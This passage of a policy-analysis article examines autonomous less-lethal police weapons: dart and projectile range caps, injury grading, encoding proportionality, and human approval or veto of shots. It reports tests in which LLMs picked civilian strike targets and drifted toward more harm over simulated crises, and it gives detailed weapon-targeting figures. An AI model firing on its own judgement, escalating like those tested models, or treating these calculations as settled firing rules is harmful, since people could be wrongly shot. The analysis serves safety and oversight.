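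A machine using the narrower cartridge could therefore fire from four metres, well within the approved range, and land its darts only about 24 centimetres apart. That is just above the 23 centimetres that Bleetman and colleagues give for incapacitation, and below the 30 that Axon and the LAPD recommend. The person would probably be in pain but still able to move, which software may well class as resistance. A minimum range of five metres would be sensible for that cartridge, and the machine has to be able to identify which cartridge it is carrying.

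The TASER 10 avoids this geometry by firing its darts separately, at up to 13.7 metres. But the shooter must hit the same person twice, and by the second shot that person has felt the first dart and is probably moving. Axon also says that this model's current won't jump a gap between clothing and skin, unlike the current from earlier models. No camera can tell in advance whether a dart will get through a winter coat. The weapon detects whether its darts have connected, so a designer could at least limit how many more it may fire after a failed connection.

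### A round takes time to arrive

UN Human Rights wants impact projectiles to be able to land within 5 centimetres of the aim point (a circle 10 centimetres across) when fired from their designated range. The standard doesn't mention movement.

If a turret fires a round at 75 metres a second and the round keeps its speed, it reaches somebody 30 metres away in 0.4 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 60 centimetres, which is 12 times the allowed miss.

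A person who steps sideways will probably avoid the round, which may then hit whoever is standing next to them. Ducking is worse. UN Human Rights allows police to aim at the lower abdomen, which is about 50 centimetres below the chin on an adult 1.75 metres tall. If the person drops into a crouch at 1.5 metres a second, an accurately aimed round hits them in the mouth. A weapon can therefore pass the accuracy test on a still target but injure a moving person's face.

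To stay within the 5-centimetre miss for a person walking across the line of fire, the round would have to arrive within a thirtieth of a second, which means firing from 2.5 metres or less. Physicians for Human Rights gives a minimum range of 10 to 15 metres for sponge rounds, so no distance meets both limits. The person would have to be practically standing still, moving no faster than about 37 centimetres a second at 10 metres, or about 12 at 30 metres.

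Software can do better by aiming ahead of a person who walks steadily, but if the person stops, the round passes 60 centimetres in front of them. Prediction helps with regular movement, but a frightened person who has just seen a gun turn towards them is likely to do something sudden.

A limit on measured speed is therefore not enough, because somebody who is standing still can duck. The range also needs a cap, based on how far the head could drop before the round arrives:

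longest range = speed of the round × (safe gap ÷ speed of the drop − delay)

The safe gap is the distance from the aim point to the chin, minus 5 centimetres for scatter. The delay is the time between the last camera image and the shot, here assumed to be a tenth of a second. For the same adult and round, the caps are as follows.

| Aim point | Safe gap | Longest range if the head drops at 1.5 m/s | Longest range if it drops at 3 m/s |
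|---|---|---|---|
| Lower abdomen | 45 cm | 15 m | about 4 m |
| Middle of the thigh | 75 cm | 30 m | about 11 m |

With a minimum range of 10 to 15 metres, aiming at the lower abdomen leaves little or no usable range even if the person crouches slowly. Aiming at the thigh leaves some usable range for a slow crouch but almost none for a fast one. A machine should therefore aim only at the legs, which is stricter than the UN guidance. The true maximum ranges are even shorter, because real rounds slow down in flight and a child's chin is closer to the thigh than an adult's.

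Manufacturers give conflicting instructions on where to aim. According to Physicians for Human Rights, some tell users to aim at the torso between the collarbones and the hips, while others tell them to avoid the upper torso and aim at the lower legs. Where the instructions conflict, the specification should override them.

Darts need a similar cap on range. A dart travelling at 50 metres a second takes 0.2 seconds to cover 10 metres. In that time, a person moving into a crouch drops 30 centimetres, roughly the distance from the lower abdomen to the part of the chest near the heart. Axon's maximum of 13.7 metres is therefore too far for a machine that must avoid the chest, unless the person is unlikely to move. TASER International warned that its weapons "are not precision-aimed".

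These limits conflict with the rule about when police may fire. UN Human Rights generally allows impact projectiles only against a violent person who poses an imminent threat of injury, and such people seldom stand still. A turret that obeyed every limit would rarely fire, perhaps only at someone standing still to throw a brick. Officers face the same physical constraints and probably do no better against moving people, but their launchers have no lock to enforce the limits. The same calculations support restricting officers' shots at moving people as much as the machine's.

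### Military estimates of injury

UN Human Rights gives no number for the "undue risk" of death or serious injury that would bar a weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW) Human Effects Characterization* (2012) requires the developer of each weapon to choose a number for the acceptable "risk of significant injury", which can be above zero, and to treat it as one of the weapon's main performance requirements.

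The Department of Defense grades injuries by the care they need. Level 0 is help that people can give themselves or each other. Level 1 is care from a first responder, including resuscitation, and level 2 is hospital treatment, including surgery. An injury is significant if it needs level 1 care or higher, is permanent, or causes death.

This is more useful to a buyer than counting "injuries", because it distinguishes a puncture that needs a plaster from a lost eye. But the definition covers injuries that the weapon causes "directly", so a seller might try to leave out falls. The grade also depends on local rules. In Los Angeles, only medical staff may remove a dart from skin, and someone who treated that rule as a medical need could class nearly every successful shot as a significant injury. A police specification should say that falls count and that routine dart removal doesn't.

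The Department of Defense also grades the evidence for each weapon from 1 (a mechanism that exists only in theory) to 9 (data from live firing and use in the field). A board of medical and safety staff reviews the evidence, and the programme's managers may present to the board but not take part in its deliberations. No weapon has to reach a particular grade. A police buyer could be stricter and require grade 8, which means evidence from people under realistic conditions. Few drone-mounted weapons would pass, because data from a hand-held launcher do not account for the drone's height, angle and vibration.

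The military adopted this system after a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The audit report, *Defense Management*, found that the Department of Defense had no clear method for estimating what these weapons do to people. Officials could also accept a contractor's test data for commercial products instead of running their own tests. A police force that buys a finished drone today is in much the same position.

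NATO has published laboratory methods for testing impact projectiles. *NATO Standardized Method for Assessing the Skin Penetration* (Robbe, Papy and colleagues, 2023) describes one that predicts whether a round will break the skin, which researchers validated with tests on dead bodies. Another NATO manual covers precision. NATO's *Head Injuries Assessment of Non-Lethal Projectiles* (2018) covers blows to the front, sides and top of the skull but leaves out the face and the back of the head. A round could therefore pass without anyone testing what it does to an eye. Laboratory results can help a buyer choose between rounds, but they don't justify relaxing the limits on aim and range.

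The average risk can also be low while some people face a much higher one. Suppose that one person in ten has a condition that raises the risk of dying from a shock from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The average risk is then about one in 9,000, but more than nine in ten of the deaths occur among people with the condition.

### What no camera can see

A machine can already measure range, shock time and height well enough to enforce a limit, but flammable vapour, ventilation and exits are harder to assess. A vapour sensor on a drone samples the air that the drone's rotors are stirring, not the air around a person ten metres away. Fixed devices have an advantage because an installer can measure a room's size and airflow in advance and rule out places that store fuel, although the installer can't know whether somebody will lock the exit later.

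No sensor can reliably detect conditions such as heart disease, recent drug use or early pregnancy from a distance, so applying the default of not firing to them would rule out every shock. The designer has to accept that result or make an exception.

The best argument for an exception is that the rules don't expect officers to detect these conditions either. The LAPD tells officers to avoid, where practicable, shocking people "known to" be pregnant or to have a pacemaker. It would be odd to let an officer shock a stranger with a hidden heart condition and forbid a machine to do the same.

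The comparison is weaker than it looks, because officers can ask about a condition or be told of one. The LAPD's rule would have no effect in software that cannot receive this information. At a minimum, the machine needs a channel through which a bystander, a dispatcher or the person targeted can report a condition and block the shot.

Hidden conditions are also likely to be more common among the people a machine would select. UN Human Rights notes that mental illness, deafness, poor eyesight or a language barrier can cause behaviour that police mistake for aggression. The COPS Office warns that people who have taken drugs have a higher risk of sudden death. Shouting, pacing and ignoring orders might all raise a threat score, and many of the people for whom a shock is most dangerous are likely to behave in these ways.

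A designer could respond by treating everybody as vulnerable. This mostly works for impact projectiles. Aiming only at the legs keeps the round away from a pregnancy, unlike aiming at the UN's "lower abdomen" target area, and a bruised thigh is probably little worse for someone with a weak heart. The approach doesn't work for electroshock weapons or irritants, because nobody knows a dose of either that is safe for everyone.

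Conditions that the system cannot detect, such as a weak heart, therefore narrow the autonomous use of impact projectiles and nearly rule out autonomous shocks and gas anywhere the public can walk in. Shocks and gas might still be acceptable at a closed site where the operator knows who could be present and has checked that none of them is at special risk. They might also be acceptable in an emergency where the person would otherwise be shot, since even someone with a weak heart is more likely to survive a shock than a bullet. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice makes a similar exception for officers, who may use a Taser or pepper spray on a child or an elderly person only if that person poses an imminent threat of serious injury. To apply that exception, a machine would have to recognise such a threat, which is the judgement it makes least reliably.

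## Turning proportionality into a rule

Shocking a man on flat ground who has dropped litter could satisfy every hard limit in the specification and still be indefensible. Proportionality also depends on what the person is about to do. A designer could write it as a ladder that matches each level of resistance to a level of force, as a comparison of expected harms, or as a list of prohibitions with that comparison applied only to the shots the list permits.

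### The force ladder

American police call the ladder a "use-of-force continuum". The National Institute of Justice's *The Use-of-Force Continuum* (2009) gives an example with five levels: an officer's presence, spoken commands, bare hands, less-lethal weapons and lethal force. Mourtgos, Adams and Baty (2021) describe a common version in which an officer may push or grab someone who passively resists, and may use a Taser, baton or pepper spray on someone who is actively aggressive.

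An engineer could quickly turn a force continuum into a lookup table, and a tester could check every row, but choosing which continuum to use is difficult. *Examining Less Lethal Force Policy and the Force Continuum* (2013), a national survey, found that more than 80 percent of responding agencies used one, but they placed the same tactics on different levels. Mourtgos and colleagues put the number of versions in use at more than 100.

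The ranking may not be real either. *Challenging the Ordinality of Police Use-of-Force Policy* (2022), by the same three researchers, analysed more than 700 incidents from one year at one large police department. It estimated the distance between types of force based on the resistance officers had met when they used each one. Pepper spray ranked below physical force, while physical force, batons and Tasers were very close together. These results describe what officers did rather than how much harm they caused, but the injury rates that Nielsen and colleagues compiled were also much lower for pepper spray than for physical force.

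Police organisations have campaigned against use-of-force ladders for years, for reasons that partly conflict. The *National Consensus Policy and Discussion Paper on Use of Force* (2017, revised 2020), written by eleven US police leadership and labour groups, "strongly discouraged" ladders because an officer might feel obliged to climb every step before answering a deadly threat. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) worries that a ladder pushes officers to escalate. An officer who sees a suicidal man with a knife may think only of the Taser, and then of the gun if the Taser fails. Police Magazine's *Should Your Agency Resurrect the Use-of-Force Continuum?* adds that ladders have never matched the case law.

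PERF's worry applies even more strongly to a turret, because it cannot physically restrain anyone. It has no option between a spoken warning and a Taser, so if a person ignores the loudspeaker, the next step is a shock. *Re-examining the Use of Force Continuum* also argues that resistance is a poor measure of danger and that perceived threat should be considered too. Ronald Armstrong, for example, resisted with all his strength by hugging a signpost, but he did not threaten anyone.

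### Comparing expected harms

The second form ignores resistance and asks whether firing would prevent more harm than it causes. In its simplest version, the machine may fire only if

p × h > t + b

- **p** is the probability that the person will attack somebody if the machine does not fire.
- **h** is the probability that the attack, if it comes, will seriously injure the victim.
- **t** is the probability that the weapon will seriously injure the person it is fired at.
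- **b** is the number of serious injuries to expect among bystanders.

The figures in the following examples are illustrative. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a man will attack a passenger, and a 50 percent chance of serious injury if he does. The left side is then 2.5 percent. If he is on flat ground with nobody in the line of fire, and a shock carries a 0.25 percent risk of serious injury, the shock easily passes the test. If he is on a staircase, where a fall raises that risk to 10 percent, the same shock fails.

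This is an advantage over the ladder, which would give the same result in both places because the man's behaviour is the same. To compute the sum, the designer must also state in numbers how much risk to the target is acceptable, which officers never have to do.

The left side needs a correction because shots sometimes fail. If a shock would stop only 60 percent of such attacks, the figure falls from 2.5 percent to 1.5 percent. A shock that hurts without incapacitating might even provoke the attack.

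Sinclair thinks programming of this kind is manageable. Drawing on the military lawyer Alan Schuller, he suggests that designers list the relevant variables, work out which ones the robot can observe, and program it to weigh the probability of outcomes against the expected value of its actions. His variables include whether the person is armed, who else is present and how far away medical help is. He would also program the robot to favour inaction unless every criterion is strictly met.

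### The chance of an attack

The result depends heavily on p. The table keeps the other figures from the example and assumes that every shot works.

| Chance of attack | Expected serious injuries from the attack | Flat ground (0.25% risk) | Staircase (10% risk) | People shocked who would not have attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | Hold fire | Hold fire | None shocked |
| 1% | 0.5% | Fire | Hold fire | 99 in 100 |
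| 5% | 2.5% | Fire | Hold fire | 95 in 100 |
| 25% | 12.5% | Fire | Fire | 75 in 100 |
| 60% | 30% | Fire | Fire | 40 in 100 |

The tipping point is (t + b) ÷ h, which is 20 percent on the staircase and 0.5 percent on flat ground. At 0.5 percent, a machine that shocked 400 people would prevent two attacks, and therefore one serious injury, but it would also cause one serious injury. The other 398 people would not have attacked anyone. A safer weapon makes this worse, because a lower t allows the machine to fire on weaker suspicion. The rule therefore also needs a minimum for p. Under the UN guidance, an imminent threat is one expected to materialise within seconds, which surely means more than a one-in-200 chance.

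Setting a minimum doesn't help if the machine estimates p badly, and an engineer may be tempted to use the detector's confidence score as p. In Taki Allen's case, the 90 percent score alleged in the lawsuit would make the left side 45 percent, enough to allow a shock even on a staircase. If p were instead the share of Omnilert's flags that warranted a call to the police, probably fewer than one in 2,500, the left side would be at most 0.02 percent, and the machine would not fire even on flat ground.

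Estimates of p are also hard to correct from experience. If a machine shocks a man and he attacks nobody, the shock may have prevented an attack, or he may never have intended one. Only encounters in which the machine did not use force show whether its estimates were right.

Irrelevant details can shift the estimate too. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* found that descriptions of people changed the models' urgency ratings mainly when a call was ambiguous, and had little effect when the danger was clear. The ambiguous calls included a man leaving a backpack at a subway station and another standing near a monument for half an hour. The largest shifts came from signs that someone was Muslim, such as a hijab or a name, even though the models were instructed to rate only what had happened. In a weapon, an ambiguous case is likely to lie near the tipping point.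 On the staircase, raising the estimate from 15 to 25 percent is enough to turn a refusal into a shock.

### What the sum leaves out

Even with a perfect estimate of p, counting "serious injuries" treats a broken wrist and a death as equal. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a man outside a bar will throw a punch, and a 5 percent chance that the punch would seriously injure someone. The chance of serious injury is again 2.5 percent, so a shock on flat ground passes. Suppose also that punches and shocks each kill one time in 10,000. Shocking every such man would cause twice as many deaths as it prevented, since only half of them would have thrown the punch. A designer could require a shock to pass a second comparison that counts only deaths, but nobody has a reliable death rate for electroshock weapons, so the designer would have to guess it.

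The sum also treats harms to different people as interchangeable. If an attack is 90 percent likely and would have a 50 percent chance of causing a serious injury, the expected number of injuries is 0.45. Gas would stop the attack, but with a 1 percent risk of serious injury to the attacker and to each of 40 bystanders, or 0.41 expected injuries in total. Using gas is therefore permitted under the sum. If a bystander's injury counts double, the total rises to 0.81 and gas is no longer permitted. UN Human Rights requires any incidental effect on bystanders to be "strictly proportional" to the objective, but it gives no weights for injuries to different people, and no experiment could determine them.

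The opposite adjustment, counting an attacker's injuries for less than a victim's, is reasonable when the person really is an attacker, but at a p of 5 percent, 19 out of 20 are not. A legislature or public oversight body should set and publish whatever weights a system uses, because a seller has an interest in weights that let the product fire.

Human Rights Watch objects, more fundamentally, that proportionality involves more than quantities. It quotes Christof Heyns's view that robots have "limited abilities to make the qualitative assessments" that decisions about human life often require. This is partly right, since somebody has to choose the weights on moral grounds. But people could make that choice in advance, so the objection is stronger against having a machine estimate p from a frightened man's behaviour than against having it do the arithmetic afterwards.

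The most serious omission is necessity, because the inequality compares firing only with doing nothing. Suppose the system could unlock a door behind the passenger, which would cut the chance of an attack from 5 percent to 0.2 percent. The expected harm would fall to 0.1 percent, less than the risk from the shock alone, so the shock would be unnecessary even though it passes the test. To test for necessity, the software has to compare all its options, including talking, backing away and waiting.

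Waiting is especially valuable because it improves the estimate of p. If a man will either turn away or charge within two seconds, a machine that waits to see which he does will shock about one such man in 20, while a machine that fires at once will shock all of them. The delay is dangerous if the passenger is already within his reach, but it is usually acceptable otherwise.

Software can compare only the options it is given, and designers can easily leave out some of the best ones. PERF quotes Cathy Lanier, then police chief in Washington, DC, on traffic stops that turn hostile. She says that if there is no immediate threat to the public, officers who already have the driver's details can step back, get a warrant and make the arrest later. A system built to resolve the encounter on the spot would probably not include that option.

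The machine's own behaviour also changes p. PERF warns that telling a suicidal person "I don't want to kill you" while pointing a gun at them may make them more likely to charge. A recorded warning from a turret could have the same effect, and the software would then record the charge as proof that its estimate was right.

The *National Consensus Policy and Discussion Paper on Use of Force* advises against requiring officers to "exhaust all means" before using deadly force, because that could impose duties beyond those set by law. This concern is fair for an officer in danger, but it is a poor reason to exempt a machine, which can check a list of alternatives in milliseconds.

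### Prohibitions first

The third form has a well-known military precedent. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech described an "ethical governor", a separate module that checks an autonomous weapon's proposed use of lethal force. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains, the governor first tests the action against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the action violates none, the governor searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

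Police could keep the order but would have to change the second stage. Collateral damage doesn't include harm to the target, which is the main harm in most police uses of less-lethal force. A police version might work like this:

1. Refuse if the shot would break a hard limit, or if the person is only passively resisting.
2. Refuse unless the chance of an attack within the next few seconds is above a fixed minimum.
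3. Refuse if an available alternative, including waiting or withdrawing, would probably do less harm.
4. Compare the expected harms, including harm to the target, and refuse unless the shot comes out ahead by a set margin.

At every step the software can only refuse force, so a favourable risk calculation never overrides a prohibition. This matters most for passive resistance. Suppose a protester sits down in a road, and the software estimates a 1 percent chance that a driver will swerve and be seriously hurt. A shock with a 0.25 percent risk would pass the proportionality calculation. The UN ban on force against passive resistance covers only force "likely" to cause moderate or severe injury, so a seller could argue that the ban doesn't apply at 0.25 percent. The prohibition would then depend on a risk calculation too. The machine's rule should therefore bar any force against passive resistance,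 however small the risk of injury.

With a minimum of, say, 50 percent in step 2, the comparison in step 4 would seldom change the decision about a knife attack. If the chance of attack is 60 percent, the left side is 30 percent, and the rule allows the shot even if the danger of falling on the blade raises t to 3 percent. But if the same man is 60 percent likely to shove someone in a queue, and one shove in 500 causes a serious injury, the left side is only 0.12 percent, so the machine holds fire even though the shove is more likely than not.

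Critics of the ethical governor point out that it has to interpret the situation before it can apply any rule. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that a war robot classifies people correctly when soldiers may not wear uniforms, a task that is extremely hard even for humans. The problem is harder still for police, because no uniform identifies a person who is about to commit an assault. Putting the prohibitions first doesn't solve it, because if the software mistakes a man's seizure for an attack, his case passes steps 1 and 2 and the calculation favours shocking him.

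Another proposal, *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), encodes the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle for judging acts that have both good and bad results. It also rules out forbidden actions first. But it presupposes a ranking of actions from forbidden upwards and a measure of how good each outcome is, and people disagree about both. The doctrine in its usual form also accepts harm only as a side effect, never as the means, so a strict reading would rule out impact projectiles, which stop people by hurting them.

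*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) argues that no encoding of ethics can fully succeed. In one example, army drones inspect the software driving cars and lorries and must use deadly force if, and only if, that software is malicious. No algorithm can answer that question correctly for every possible program. This is a weak objection to a police weapon because it only rules out a machine that always makes the right choice. Nobody holds officers to that standard, and a machine that holds fire whenever it can't decide would not need to meet it.

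### Tests of AI models

Instead of using the formula, designers might ask a general AI model whether force would be proportionate. Tests from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how models handle related questions, but none tested whether a model could watch an encounter and judge if a shock would be justified.

*Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude on 75 questions based on South Korean police manuals. On a five-point scale, the manuals' answers averaged 3.88 and the models' answers averaged between 2.69 and 3.06. The models did worst on emergency calls. Some of their answers were factually correct but left out warnings about legal risks such as unlawful arrest. The models had no access to the manuals, so the test partly measured whether they had memorised Korean procedure. A current model that could look up the manual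 would probably close much of the gap.

Knowing the rules is different from balancing interests. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared two models' reasoning with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and found the models' analysis of proportionality shallow. In a case about Turkish prisons, both scored poorly on that step, apparently because their analysis left out the court's practical concern for a workable security system. The models were also biased towards predicting that a government had violated someone's rights, which in a weapon would at least favour not firing.

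A model can also learn the wrong standard. One multiple-choice question in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on US military doctrine, is about proportionality in self-defence. The correct answer allows force to exceed the intensity of the hostile act, as long as its nature, duration and scope don't exceed what is required. An option that calls for the lowest possible force counts as wrong. UN Human Rights tells police to use "only the minimum force required", so a model tuned to do well on the military test might be worse suited to police work.

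Models may also become more tolerant of harm as an encounter goes on. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated international crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose military actions over several turns. All three chose some civilian targets, from an average of 0.9 strikes per simulation for Gemini to 3.47 for Llama. The average score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These are older models playing governments at war, so the numbers don't transfer to less-lethal force against one person. But a weapon that reassesses someone every second also makes a long series of linked decisions, and testing each judgement in isolation would miss this kind of drift.

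The closest test to real policing, by Mustafa and Husain, used body-camera footage. They tagged recordings in which someone later challenged the police's use of force in court or at a hearing or inquest, but did not score the models on whether that force was justified. Doing so would have been a useful start, although 27 recordings are very few, and cases that reach a court offer little guidance on the many encounters in which an officer rightly never fired.

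## Human approval, override and stopping

If software can't reliably assess whether force is proportionate, a designer can give a person some control over when the machine fires. That person might approve every shot, cancel shots during a countdown, or switch the machine on for a particular place and period and leave it to run. A seller could call any of these "human control", but the results differ greatly when the person is slow, distracted or mistaken.

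### What happens if the person does nothing

| Form of control | What the person must see and know | Time available | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | The target's hands and movements, who is nearby, what led up to this moment | As long as the danger allows | No shot |
| Veto during a countdown | The same, and that a countdown has begun | The countdown, minus signal delays | The machine fires |
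| Authorisation of a zone or period | Who could enter and why, and whether any of them is at special risk | Hours or days beforehand | The machine may fire until the authorisation ends |

An operator makes the same judgement from the same evidence whether the machine needs approval or only allows a veto, but the two differ in what happens when the operator doesn't answer in time. Suppose the operator misses a fifth of the alerts from the railway station camera that flagged about 100 harmless people and ten dangerous ones. If the machine needs approval, about two dangerous people go unstopped. If it only allows a veto, it shoots about 20 harmless people. A veto is defensible only where nearly all alerts are genuine, which is true of few public places.

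According to the design magazine Core77, the owner of a PaintCam Eve can set it to send a phone alert requesting approval to fire. A buyer should find out what the device does if nobody responds.

Someone who authorises a zone judges a place instead of a person. That judgement can be well informed. For example, a bank manager who locks a vault at night knows that nobody has a reason to be inside. But it can't account for later events, such as a fire that brings firefighters through the door. Amnesty International's objection that police must keep reassessing a situation is therefore strongest here. A timer would help, for instance by ending the authorisation after 30 minutes unless someone checks the site and renews it, but the system would still count as autonomous.

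### Counting the seconds

Whether a person can usefully approve or veto a shot depends on how long the decision takes. Heusler and Sutter (2022), in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, describe an experiment in which suspects pointing a gun at the ground needed 0.36 seconds on average to raise it and fire, while officers already aiming at them needed 0.38 seconds to respond. Those officers were watching for one movement, but an operator just called to a screen must first work out what is going on. *Experience-Dependent Effects to Situational Awareness in Police Officers*, an eye-tracking study, stresses the importance of the first five seconds for recognising a threat. Experts in the study spent about 1.5 seconds just looking at the surroundings, and novices spent about two.

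The timeline below combines these figures with assumptions about everything else. A buyer should replace the assumptions with measurements from the real network and control room.

| Step | Quick case | Slow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software confirms a detection over several frames | 0.5 s | 1 s | Assumed |
| Alert and video reach the operator | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | Assumed |
| Operator turns to the right screen | 0.5 s | 3 s | Assumed |
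| Operator grasps the scene | 2 s | 5 s | Eye-tracking figures, rounded |
| Operator decides and presses a button | 0.4 s | 1 s | Quick case from officers already aiming; slow case assumed |
| Command reaches the weapon | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | Assumed |
| Dart or projectile reaches the person | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | A dart over 10 metres; a projectile over 30 |
| **Total** | **3.9 s** | **11.4 s** | |

If a five-second warning starts as soon as the software confirms a detection, the quick operator's veto reaches the weapon 3.2 seconds into the warning, less than two seconds before it would fire. The slow operator's veto arrives about ten seconds after the warning starts, when the weapon has already fired and a five-second shock has only 0.2 seconds left to run.

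The UN counts a threat as imminent if it is expected within "several seconds", and a quick operator could approve a shot in time only towards the upper end of that range. An attack two seconds away will be over before an operator who has just received the alert understands what is happening.

### Is speed a reason to delegate?

These figures suggest a problem with letting software fire because people are too slow. Speed is a reason to delegate only when a human has no time to judge, and in those cases nobody can correct the software's mistake before it hurts someone.

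The first half of the dilemma is well supported. The company behind the school drones aims to respond within five seconds of an alarm, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate the attacker within 60, according to Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters*. A pilot who needs several seconds to understand the scene can use much of the flight to do so. Letting software fire would save perhaps one or two of those 60 seconds.

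Most of the delay in the timeline also comes from calling the operator late. An operator who has watched the encounter from the start needs no alert and little time to understand the situation. The remaining steps take 0.9 seconds: 0.2 for the video, 0.4 to react, 0.1 for the command and 0.2 for the dart. Software that takes half a second to confirm what it detects needs 0.7 seconds, including the dart's flight. Both figures are optimistic, because telling a phone from a gun takes either of them extra time, and an attacker who needs only 0.36 seconds is faster than both. But if the figures are roughly right, autonomy mainly saves the cost of having someone watch.

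The second half is weaker, because people accept airbags even though nobody can correct them in time either. They accept them because a crash sensor measures something simple and rarely gets it wrong. An equally reliable weapon might deserve the same acceptance, but software that has to predict what a stranger is about to do is far less reliable.

Designers can also avoid part of the dilemma by automating the fast steps that do little harm. While the operator is still working out what is happening, software could sound a siren, turn on the lights or lock a door between the two people. If the alert turns out to be false, staff can reverse these steps and apologise.

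That leaves attacks between about one and four seconds away, with no operator already watching and no milder measure that would work. Such attacks happen, but anyone who wants a machine to fire on its own should have to show that they are common enough at the proposed site to justify the machine's shooting of harmless people.

### How people treat a machine's advice

Even with enough time, an operator may simply agree with the software. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone-strike task with 135 people. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer, and then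 they chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot's opinions were random, and it presented itself to participants as a fallible partner and stressed that the decision was theirs. They still reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time when it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent initially to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed, slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

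This was partly a test of memory, and participants couldn't look at the marked image again. Deferring to a second observer is reasonable when you are unsure what you saw. But an operator with a blurred picture of a man's hand is in much the same position.

People are better at rejecting wrong advice when they can check it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 young members of the public to identify aircraft from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then received advice, some of it wrong, from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9 percent.

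Those percentages include trials with correct advice. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates rose to about 8 and 18 percent. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, perhaps because they were confident in their first answer. With a weapon, rejecting correct advice would usually mean not firing at a real attacker.

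Other recent experiments are less encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75 percent of the time. People overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so their final decisions were right only about 64 percent of the time, less often than if they had always agreed with the AI. Depending on the interface, they overrode between 35 and 44 percent of the wrong advice, and richer interfaces did not help them tell good advice from bad. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which the AI had low confidence, where human judgement should matter most. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but brought no significant gain when it was wrong.

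By contrast, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people reviewing court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, and that the gains from good advice outweighed the harm from bad advice. However, court papers stay the same during a review, while a situation that might call for force can change. Omnilert's reviewers, who had up to two minutes to clear Taki Allen, also helped to filter out most of the objects its software flagged.

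A buyer therefore shouldn't treat the operator as an independent second check. Suppose the software wrongly flags one harmless person in 1,000. A seller who assumes that operators catch nine in ten of these mistakes would promise one wrongful shot per 10,000 people. If operators catch only four in ten, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, there would be six. The operator may also become a weaker check as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review finding that people follow wrong advice more often when the automation is consistently accurate. Total errors could still fall, but operators would catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes.

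An approver's screen should probably show live video and footage of the ten seconds before the alert, without a label such as "threat, 90 percent". In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict helped them when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong.

### Patriot, Vincennes and Gettysburg

Military crews have made these mistakes despite far more training than a school or shopping centre is likely to provide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot crews shot down both, killing three airmen. These were two of only 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*).

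The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Over 30 days, the crews faced nine enemy missiles among about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. As in the railway station problem, real targets were rare, with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

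Hawley is reluctant to blame the operators. Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training, which was largely rote drills, did not cover this. The army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The operators had the authority to refuse a shot, but Hawley argues that "uncritical acquiescence" to a machine's recommendation is not effective supervision.

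People can also die when operators reject a correct output. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The Patriot shootings are not enough reason to give people the last word, nor is Vincennes enough reason to give it to software. Requiring both the human and the software to agree before anyone fires might have prevented all three shootings, provided the Patriot operators had really checked. The drawback is that either one can wrongly block a justified shot. With a less-lethal weapon, wrongly holding fire is usually a better error than wrongly firing, though not when the weapon is replacing a gun.

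An override is also useless if nobody uses it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, those on board mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The Navy blamed a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", which roughly means crew members speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake.

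### Firing needs a fresh yes

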